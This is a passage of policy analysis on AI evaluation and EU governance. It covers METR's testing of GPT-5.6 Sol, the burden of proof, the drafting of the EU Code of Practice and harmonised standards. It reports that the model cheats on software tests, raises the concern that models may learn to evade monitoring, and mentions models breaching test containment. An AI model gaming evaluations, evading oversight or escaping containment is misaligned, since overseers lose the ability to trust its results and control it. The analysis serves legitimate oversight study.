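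The international network recommends preregistration, in which testers agree on their objectives and methods before they collect data. METR already had a standard method, so it could not pick the number it liked. But even a fixed rule can give a poor measurement. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, in which case counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. This would also benefit a developer whose model cheats a lot, since the model would look less capable and the developer would face fewer duties. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR for measuring a capable model. Only five of the test's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

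Drafters should therefore specify how to score a cheating attempt, what counts as cheating, how to detect it and what happens when a result depends on it. One option is to calculate the score under each reasonable method and, if the scores fall on both sides of the limit, declare the test inconclusive and repeat it with repaired tasks. The problem would come up more than once, since reviewing cheating also cut METR's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, from about 13 hours to 6.

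METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be correct, but it rested on expert judgement and OpenAI's own scores, with little support from METR's test.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

If good tests can leave this much doubt, governments have to decide whether to regulate before the evidence improves. In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments commit heavily to a policy. The argument for this standard is that a premature rule can ban something useful or force companies to spend money on a safeguard that doesn't work.

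Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on harms that have not happened before. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also found that the article did not disclose that five of its 17 co-authors had ties to for-profit companies. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

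Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding the release of a model. "Process" regulation governs how they work, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a duty to report, because the reports would provide evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process duties or institutions. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and five in part, while the United States had only one in full.

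This distinction resolves most of the dispute, because the two groups now mostly agree about duties to produce evidence. By July 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group were themselves recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. They also acknowledged the tobacco precedent and listed many of their outside positions.

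Casper and colleagues still differ from Bommasani's group on duties to act. They call limited understanding a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" reason to postpone substantive rules, so they would sometimes impose a limit without the evidence that Bommasani's group originally wanted. They also defend using training compute to trigger process duties, because the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying on compute alone. This disagreement over compute is smaller than it sounds, because a poor proxy does less damage if it triggers only paperwork rather than a ban.

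Casper and colleagues are too confident about costs, though. They call the downside of wrongly requiring a company to register "practically negligible", which is plausible for registration, but producing good evidence can be much more expensive. Participants in the biology trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the result was still inconclusive. Requiring such a trial for every new model would burden developers heavily, even though it would not restrict what they may release. Drafters could reserve the requirement for models that cheaper tests have already flagged.

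A duty to produce evidence may also change nothing if nobody has to read it. Casper and colleagues expect documents to influence companies through courts and public scrutiny, since a judge could compare one developer's precautions with another's. Without a legal duty, companies have a reason not to write down the dangers they notice, because the record could later be used against them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest tying evidence to action more directly, by having governments agree in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. People could accept such a plan even if they disagree about whether the danger is coming.

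### Who has to prove what

An agreement of that kind also has to cover inconclusive evidence, which is what governments will often have. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, as it did in the invented trial with 100 novices. With the real trial's interval of −9 to +6 points for the three core tasks, different rules would lead to these results:

| Rule | Limit of 5 points | Limit of 15 points |
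|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only if the authority shows that uplift is above the limit | Not required | Not required |
| Safeguards if the best estimate is above the limit | Not required | Not required |
| Safeguards unless the developer shows that uplift is below the limit | Required | Not required |

Who has the burden of proof also affects what research developers do. If the authority has to prove danger, a developer gains nothing from a large trial and may prefer a small one, whose confidence interval is too wide to prove anything. If the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to pay for a large trial that gives a precise result. This is a strong argument for putting the burden on the developer, which also has the model and the money to test it. But small companies may be unable to afford the proof, and useful models could stay off the market because nobody could show that a rare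 harm won't happen.

Placing the burden on developers also gives them a reason to choose a test that makes their model look safe. If a company ran a trial of the same size with a task so hard that nobody in either group finished it, the upper end of the interval by Newcombe's method would be just under 5 points. The company would then meet a 5-point limit without learning anything about its model. A rule could prevent this by requiring evidence that the test can detect uplift, for instance that trained biologists usually complete the task in the time allowed.

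*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) places part of the burden on developers. Signatories will often have to use at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. No trial with 153 people could conclusively rule out a rare catastrophe, so read literally, the exception will seldom apply. But the passage concerns the choice of method, so a developer that uses the best available test and gets an ambiguous result has met this part of the Code. Somebody still has to decide what the result means.

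The burden of proof could also differ by claim. A public body is better placed to show that a hazard is real, since the evidence may come from intelligence, crime statistics or several companies' incidents. It is reasonable to require the developer to show that its test is valid and its safeguard works, because it designed or chose both. Neither side can prove where the threshold should be, so an accountable public body has to set it and give its reasons. Under this division, a company could not use the weakest claim to avoid every duty, and it would not have to prove that its product is harmless in general.

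### Access for outside researchers

If developers produce most of the evidence, someone else has to be able to check it. The Code's safety chapter requires independent external evaluations, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already complied, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. Benchmark performance helps determine whether two models are similarly safe, so a weak benchmark could exempt a model from the external evaluation most likely to expose the benchmark's weakness.

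METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the access evaluators need. OpenAI provided the final version, a version without the usual restrictions, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR needed the unrestricted version to tell whether the model was unable to do something or was refusing. Some questions require more access than this. METR worries that future models may appear better behaved because they have learned to evade monitoring, and says checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

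The terms of an evaluator's contract matter as much as the evaluator's access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, and it considers it reasonable for a company to check for trade secrets. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". A standard could limit such reviews to confidential details, set a deadline for them and let the evaluator state publicly that the company had removed something. A regulator could settle disputes about what is confidential.

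Researchers without a contract can lose their accounts or be sued, because testing a safeguard means trying to break it, which usually violates the developer's terms of use. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", a promise of legal protection for people who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Casper and colleagues would make developers state whether they offer one, and would also protect employees who report violations. Under a voluntary promise, however, the company whose product failed decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and an independent body would be a better judge of that.

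Access also creates risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners. Some cyber evaluations lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so an escape from the test environment can affect people who never agreed to take part. Legal protection could therefore depend on secure test conditions, which many university laboratories can't provide. Public institutes could host the riskiest tests for them, provided that the institutes don't also decide which findings the laboratories may publish.

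## Drafting by independent experts: the EU Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, including its rule on external evaluations, between October 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 people and organisations could comment on the drafts, but the experts decided what went in. This let them work quickly. It also meant that participants could rarely find out why the experts had rejected a suggestion.

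### Who held the pen

On 30 July 2024, the European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) invited developers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to take part. Organisations had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbying organisations, and developers had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Everyone the AI Office accepted joined a plenary that met only online. Participants could choose among four working groups, on transparency and copyright, on identifying and assessing systemic risks, on technical measures against those risks, and on governance inside companies.

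The AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs of these groups from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered. Their job was to moderate the discussions, combine the comments and write the drafts. The final text was supposed to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into practice convincingly. The plenary had no vote, so a proposal's popularity did not determine whether it was adopted.

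The 13 chairs and vice-chairs signed the opening statement of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures while also chairing the International AI Safety Report, so the EU had at least one person both assessing the evidence and helping to write the rules. Rishi Bommasani, who had called for a high evidentiary standard in AI policy, was a vice-chair for transparency and copyright. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

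The drafters were independent of the companies, but the AI Office, the future regulator, ran the process and had a large part in the work. It wrote the proposal from which the second group developed its list of systemic risks, hired consultants to support the chairs, and worked with the chairs to keep the text consistent.

### Three drafts and a delay

Alongside the call, the AI Office held a public consultation that drew nearly 430 submissions for the first draft. The plenary opened on 30 September 2024 and the chairs began work in October, so they had about seven months until the deadline in early May 2025. They called their first draft "light in detail" and filled it with open questions for participants.

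| Text | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment | Days from deadline to next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 55 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | 102 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | – | – |

According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and published the second three weeks after the deadline. During those weeks they also presented their work to national experts on the AI Board and to members of the European Parliament. The third draft contained two commitments on transparency and copyright for all developers, and 16 on safety and security for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to the Commission's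 *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

The third draft came about three weeks late and the final text more than two months late. Companies then had 23 days to study it before their legal duties began. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, but there is public evidence of US pressure. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

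The last interval was the longest and the least visible to outsiders. Participants got no fourth draft to comment on. On 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Their article is an opinion piece by critics of those companies. But if that access did change the text, the other participants had no chance to respond before publication.

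### How comments reached the drafters

Participants could comment in writing through an online form, answer the chairs' polls or take part in working group meetings. The Commission describes these meetings as a chance to give verbal feedback and ask the chairs questions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, gives a less flattering account based on lobby papers and interviews, some with unnamed insiders. Participants submitted questions beforehand on the platform Slido and voted for each other's. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, though some sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Most people could not unmute themselves or use a chat, only react to speakers with emojis. Those who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, sometimes before they had seen the document under discussion.

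The timetable also made the meetings less useful. Written comments on the second draft were due on 15 January 2025, but the governance group, which dealt with external evaluation, met on 16 January. Its members had to finish their comments before they heard the chairs explain the text or learned what other participants thought of it.

Developers had their own workshops with the chairs because the Code was mainly for them. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a fourth round in late March 2025. The AI Office had promised everyone in the plenary the minutes of these workshops, and the Commission repeated the promise in December. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said in April 2025 that participants had not received the minutes. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop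 only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

The call asked the chairs to combine the comments, but it did not ask them to reply. The Commission's announcements describe the changes between drafts only in general terms, such as clarifications and "essential details", and give no reasons for rejecting particular comments. Participants who compared two drafts could see that their suggestion was missing, but not whether the chairs thought it mistaken, outside the scope of the law or likely to put companies off signing.

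Publishing review comments with replies, as the IPCC does, would have helped, and it need not have taken very long. If each of the 354 submissions made five points and each reply took ten minutes, answering them all would have taken about 295 hours, or 23 hours for each of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs. That is a lot to ask of experts with other jobs in the three weeks before the second draft, but they could have grouped similar comments or published the replies later, since even a late reply shows whether a decision rested on evidence.

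### External evaluation from draft to enforcement

The rule on external evaluation shows how hard it is to reconstruct the reasons for a change. The AI Office mentioned third-party audits in its consultation questionnaire before the chairs had written anything. Two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, writing for IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, objected that such audits went beyond the Code's core task.

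Under the first draft, companies would commit to independent expert assessment of their models' risks and safeguards "as appropriate", especially for the most severe risks. Before releasing a model, they would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office or a suitable third party. After release, they would give independent researchers access and resources, and promise not to retaliate against legitimate research. The chairs left some questions open, asking when outside assessment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", who would be an appropriate evaluator, and how the Code could allow for the "current immaturity of the industry".

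The second draft met resistance. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobby paper in the German parliament's register, objects that "mandatory third-party risk assessments" could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. A nonprofit representative who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had also pushed back on external evaluation, though far less than on copyright.

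The final text kept the requirement, with the exceptions for "similarly safe" models and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception addresses the bottleneck described in the lobby paper, but it also addresses the chairs' question about an immature industry, which they had asked before the second draft. The first addresses their question about when outside assessment is unnecessary. Lobbying may have produced these exceptions, or the chairs might have added them anyway.

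The final text did not settle who is qualified to evaluate a model. The AI Office later held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office has also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

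The AI Office has begun enforcement by sending developers its first formal requests for information, which covered external evaluation among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Both dates fall within a month of the Commission gaining its enforcement powers.

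### How discrimination moved down the list

The list of systemic risks determines which dangers a developer has to test for, and one item on it changed considerably during drafting.

| Text | Treatment of large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft | One of the listed systemic risks |
| Second draft | Still a systemic risk, but the chairs add a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration" |
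| Third draft | In the weaker category |
| Final text | Not among the four risks every signatory must assess, but signatories must look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights |

The four risks in the final text are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

Under the third draft, companies had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Van der Geest objected that this left companies to decide what was foreseeable. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying. It obtained papers in which Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for discrimination to become an optional risk.

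The identical wording strongly suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source. The timing also fits the lobbying explanation, but there is a legal explanation as well. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a far less capable model can discriminate on a large scale, for instance when many employers use it to screen job applicants. The chairs may have decided that discrimination did not fit the definition, though they could have decided the opposite because the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights. The companies may have changed the chairs' minds with this legal argument, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

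The final text moved back a little towards what civil society had wanted, since companies cannot simply ignore risks outside the four. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomes the wider range of risks and says the drafters took up feedback on earlier versions. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies and civil society groups, so its approval does not show which side prevailed. Companies still have considerable discretion, because they do the first search for further risks themselves.

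### Two opposite complaints about influence

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that developers had "structural advantages" throughout the drafting. The two lawyers writing for IAPP, shortly after the first draft, thought developers had too small a role. They pointed out that developers, for whom the Code was intended, made up only about 4% of the participants, and that the chairs and vice-chairs were mostly academics with little practical experience. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

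These complaints are compatible, because the lawyers counted participants and the campaigners looked at access to the people writing the text. Developers made up 4% of the 1,000 participants but roughly 8% of the organisations. The second figure is derived from numbers given by Corporate Europe Observatory. It found 15 US companies on the reported list for the developers' workshops and described them as nearly half the total, so the list had a little over 30 names, and it put the number of organisations in the whole process at nearly 400.

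The plenary held no votes, so neither percentage is a good measure of influence. A large group could vote a question to the top of the Slido list, but those votes could not put a sentence into the Code. Access to the chairs probably mattered more, and developers clearly had more of it. They also had the staff to use it. One nonprofit source said that large technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined, and many of those organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process.

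The lawyers had a reasonable legal argument for the separate workshops. The AI Act lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while other groups "may support the process". The developers' technical knowledge is another reason to hear from them in detail, but it doesn't explain why the other participants apparently never saw the minutes.

Access only gives a group the chance to influence a text. To find out whether any group succeeded, researchers would have to compare what each one asked for with what changed. Corporate Europe Observatory did some of this. Besides its finding on discrimination, it reported that a duty to check other people's datasets for copyright compliance became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. However, it concentrated on requests that succeeded, and a full study would also count those that failed. Suppose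 developers made 50 requests and the chairs accepted 20, while civil society groups made 200 and the chairs accepted 60. Developers would have the higher success rate, at 40% against 30%, but civil society would have contributed three times as many changes. Researchers would then have to judge how important each change was.

Even that study would miss any concessions the chairs made without being asked, because they knew that developers could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened not to sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative thought the organisers did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Google eventually signed, but Meta did not. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while some other civil society groups feared that leaving would weaken the text further and that staying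 would lend it their approval.

The campaigners and the lawyers did agree about the consultants. The lawyers did not object to administrative help but warned against letting consultants screen participants' input and draw conclusions from it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the consultants later reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. The consultants were a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone helped companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Intellera belonged to the consulting group Accenture, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank.

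Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups had consulted, cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that the consultants distorted a summary. But a summary can leave out a good argument without anyone noticing, so the AI Office could have let participants check how the consultants summarised their comments.

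Speed and technical difficulty also kept people out. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow. Copyright holders also didn't know who else was taking part. The organisers could easily have published a list of participants with their affiliations, but when Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants, she didn't get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

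### Assessment and signatures

After publication, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Both had followed the drafting closely. The Commission's AI Office had appointed the drafters, and the Board's national experts had discussed the text with them since November 2024. Their involvement made a late rejection unlikely, which was useful because the legal deadline was close. It also meant that nobody new to the text checked whether the drafters had missed something.

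By September 2026, the European Commission's list of full signatories had fallen to 21, from 28 in April. Eight names were gone, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission gave no reason on either list. None of the eight is a major developer of general-purpose models, so the change makes little difference to the safety chapter. Meta's absence matters much more, since a single large developer can release a model that millions of people use.

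### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that have signed the Code can now discuss its interpretation with the AI Office in a permanent group, the Signatory Taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) names OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members. Only signatories can join. Membership is optional, but most signatories had joined by the launch, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce* (Werner, 2026). The AI Office chairs the group and publishes its rules and member list.

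Members of the Taskforce exchange views on how to apply the Code's commitments, discuss new research and technical developments, and can comment on draft guidance, though the AI Office must still hold its usual public consultations on that guidance. The Taskforce may also collect views from outsiders. It has no announced power to change the Code or make decisions for the AI Office. It must meet at least once a year and had met four times by mid-July 2026.

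According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), members met on 17 July and discussed how developers can monitor a model's use after release and what copyright holders should be able to learn about the software that collects training data. They also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which let a developer go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor may already have released an unsafe one. The reasoning is that the developer's model then adds little further danger.

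The AI Office told members that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If the Office counted one company's unsafe release as exceptional, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all the others. Suppose a competitor's model raises novices' success at a dangerous task by 10 percentage points, and a second developer wants to release a model that raises it by 12. The second model adds 2 points compared with the competitor's, but it could add much more in practice if more people can use it or if the competitor later withdraws its own model. Outside scientists could test such claims and have no product to release, but they have no seats in the Taskforce.

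During the drafting, independent experts wrote the text and developers advised them. In the Taskforce, developers discuss the meaning of that text with the regulator, while outside scientists take part only by invitation. The reasons are that companies are more likely to describe a problem with their safeguards if their competitors' critics are not in the room, and that the AI Office needs to hear about such problems early. But the public gets only high-level summaries, which leave out commercially confidential matters. Readers of the July meeting summary, for example, cannot tell which companies wanted to use marginal-risk clauses or what evidence they offered.

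Outside scientists can also contribute separately, through the European Commission's scientific panel. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since. At the meeting on 23 November 2026, members also discussed future work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, dangerous weapons and loss of control.

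The panel therefore deals with some of the same questions as the Taskforce, but only the AI Office takes part in both. The AI Office could invite a few panel members when the Taskforce discusses evaluation methods or marginal risk, since the Taskforce is already allowed to hear from outsiders. Companies might speak less freely in front of people who advise on enforcement, although the regulator that can fine them already chairs the meetings. If that became a problem, the AI Office could instead send the panel the technical claims without the companies' names and publish the panel's replies.

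## How formal standards committees work

The experts on a European standards committee have to agree on a draft, national standards bodies vote on it, and the European Commission decides whether to give it legal effect. Nobody on the committee can end an argument by choosing a wording, as the 13 people who wrote the Code could. A single group can easily delay a standard, though it can't easily write one alone.

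The EU has relied on this procedure since 1985, when it began putting only "essential requirements" into its product laws and leaving the technical details to standards.

### From request to citation

Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, divide the procedure into six steps:

1. The Commission writes a request that lists the legal duties to cover and sets a delivery date. It consults the standards organisations first and needs the approval of EU governments' representatives. The organisations can refuse, but they usually accept even when they doubt that they can meet the date.
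2. Volunteer experts, most of them appointed by national standards bodies, draft the text in working groups.
3. In the public enquiry, each national body gathers comments in its own country, votes on the draft and sends the comments to the working group. The experts can accept a comment, find a compromise or reject it.
4. National bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text. A body that votes yes can propose only minor edits at this stage.
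5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks it against the request and the law. If it passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, with an annex that shows which clause covers which legal duty.

CEN and CENELEC weight the formal vote much as EU governments weight theirs in the Council. A text passes if at least 55% of the members voting are in favour and their countries have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count. If only the 27 EU countries voted, Germany and France, with about 34% of the population, couldn't quite block a text together, but they could with Austria. The 13 smallest countries could also block it, despite having only about a tenth of the population, because the other 14 make up just 52% of the members.

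Most disputes never come to a vote, because the experts are supposed to reach consensus first. The standards bodies define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. They also expect an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments, but they don't require unanimity. Someone, usually the chair, therefore has to judge whether an objection is sustained and whether the objectors are important enough to count. That person can probably overrule a lone expert who dislikes a clause, but probably not an industry that keeps objecting to it.

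Suppose developers oppose a 5-point limit on biological uplift. Their experts can keep objecting while the working group drafts. If that fails, they can persuade a few national bodies to criticise the limit in the enquiry. The working group may reject those comments, but it then risks "no" votes, another round of drafting and a second vote. Deleting the limit is the quickest way to avoid this. Pouget and colleagues note that working groups sometimes drop very controversial material, and that the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission requested. A determined minority can therefore get a clause removed without winning the vote, by making it seem too much trouble to keep. Consumer groups could use the same tactic against a weak limit, if they have enough people to sustain it.

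### JTC 21's schedule

JTC 21 started work two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and three years before the final text existed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | JTC 21 begins work |
| May 2023 | The Commission adopts its first request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts |
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the deadline |
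| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a new deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | The draft on quality management goes to public enquiry |
| June 2026 | The formal vote on it closes |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish it as EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

The missed deadline had no automatic consequences, because the request stayed in force. Some of the delay came from arguments about which standards to write at all. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's own research service, reports that agreeing on new projects and their scope strained the committees' decision-making. A September 2025 presentation to EU governments, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), added that the subject was technically complex, the standards were the first of their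 kind, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting. The official aims of including more people and finishing quickly conflicted.

Pouget and colleagues point out that, as with AI, standards for medical devices and radio equipment were late.

The replacement deadline, August 2026, was also when the first high-risk duties were due to apply. The Commission still had to review each standard after publication, so even if JTC 21 had delivered on the last permitted day, companies would have had no presumption of conformity when the duties began. The Omnibus later postponed the duties, which removed the conflict.

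In February 2025, the European Commission reviewed the draft standards to find problems before they were final. According to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, about a dozen officials read every draft against a checklist the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people can reproduce the tests. The officials found faults in the drafts' structure and scope, in how detailed the technical requirements were, and in how the standards fitted together.

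The Commission has not published the comments on each draft, so outsiders can't tell whether the requirements were mostly too vague or too detailed. The JRC brief had already warned against requirements that are "overly abstract or open". A clause telling companies to "use suitable accuracy measures", for instance, would let almost any company claim it complies. Poor fit between standards matters because they depend on each other. The JRC expects the data standard to require measures for the risks a company finds under the risk management standard, so a change to one may force a change to the other.

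The review took place only two months before the deadline, too late for major revisions. But it could hardly have happened much earlier, because the last of the requested projects did not enter drafting until September 2024.

CEN and CENELEC first tried to speed up the work by shortening administrative steps, adding staff and money, and asking national bodies to send better comments that reflected agreement within their countries. In October 2025, they announced two exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the public enquiry could be published without a formal vote.

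Skipping the vote saves months, but it makes the enquiry the last chance to stop a text. A country whose comments the working group rejected can no longer vote against the result, and no country votes on changes made after the enquiry. The small drafting group has a similar drawback, because it gives a few people some of the influence that the Code's chairs had. For EN 18286, CEN seems to have held the formal vote anyway. CEN's catalogue entry *prEN 18286* (2025) shows the draft going to enquiry on 30 October 2025, and its later entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows the vote closing on 11 June 2026.

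EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal, and public sources showed no second one by early December 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the standard's presumption of conformity covers the quality management duties in Article 17. The other nine areas in the request, including risk management and cybersecurity, still had no cited standard. The citation came almost three years and five months after the first request, and quality management was probably among the easier subjects, because companies in many industries have had such systems for decades.

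### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

JTC 21 might have saved much of that time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. European standards bodies normally prefer to reuse international work, partly because world trade rules discourage countries from using their own standards as trade barriers. But the Commission found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

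ISO's general standard on risk management defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the organisation chooses the objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The JRC makes the same distinction, between protecting an organisation's objectives and protecting the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants, and a fault in it wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified people a year. Fixing the fault would cost €200,000, but the company expects to pay only €20,000 a year in settlements because hardly any of those people find out why they were rejected. If the company considers only the risk to its own finances, it could reasonably leave the fault alone for years. Under the Act's definition, however, the risk is the harm to the 1,000 applicants, whether or not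 any of them complains.

Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001 have to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, so a conscientious company could use the standard and still fix the fault. But the company decides how much weight to give those effects against its other objectives. That discretion is acceptable in a voluntary standard for companies that want to be well run, but it means that following the standard doesn't prove a company has met a legal duty to other people.

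Anyone turning a company document into a public standard therefore has to check whose losses it includes and who decides how much loss is acceptable. This applies to both Appia's specifications and developers' safety frameworks. With systemic risk, public losses can far exceed private ones. A developer worth €10 billion can lose at most about €10 billion, even if someone uses its model to cause a pandemic that costs a hundred times as much. A framework that sensibly protects the company could still allow far too much risk to everyone else.

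Drafters can still borrow the parts that don't depend on whose risk it is, such as rules on keeping records or approving changes. Borrowing more would be faster, but it would also bring in the company's definition of acceptable risk, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### What the Commission has to answer for

Private organisations write European standards, so it was long unclear how far the EU was legally responsible for them. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have answered part of this question.

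In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised European standard, because such a standard is part of EU law once it has been cited in the Official Journal. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the procedure, including its "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations and its check of the final draft. The case concerned the standard for crushed stone. A builder had sued his supplier after the stone beneath a Dublin youth centre swelled and cracked the building, and the Irish Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

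The Commission accepts both responsibilities. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote, and five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. Since the judgment, the Commission has also revised its template for requests and started publishing citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It can hire consultants to assess finished standards for other laws, but it assesses AI Act standards itself.

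However, the Commission maintains that it can't interfere with the technical content as long as the drafters follow the procedure and the text matches the law. This is easy to apply when a draft leaves out a duty altogether, but much harder when the draft sets a number. If a standard allowed 15 points of uplift, the Commission would have to decide whether that protects people as much as the law requires, which is a judgement about both science and acceptable risk. It couldn't change the 15 to a 5, but it could refuse to cite the standard, then ask for a new draft or consider common specifications.

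Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard after it has been cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

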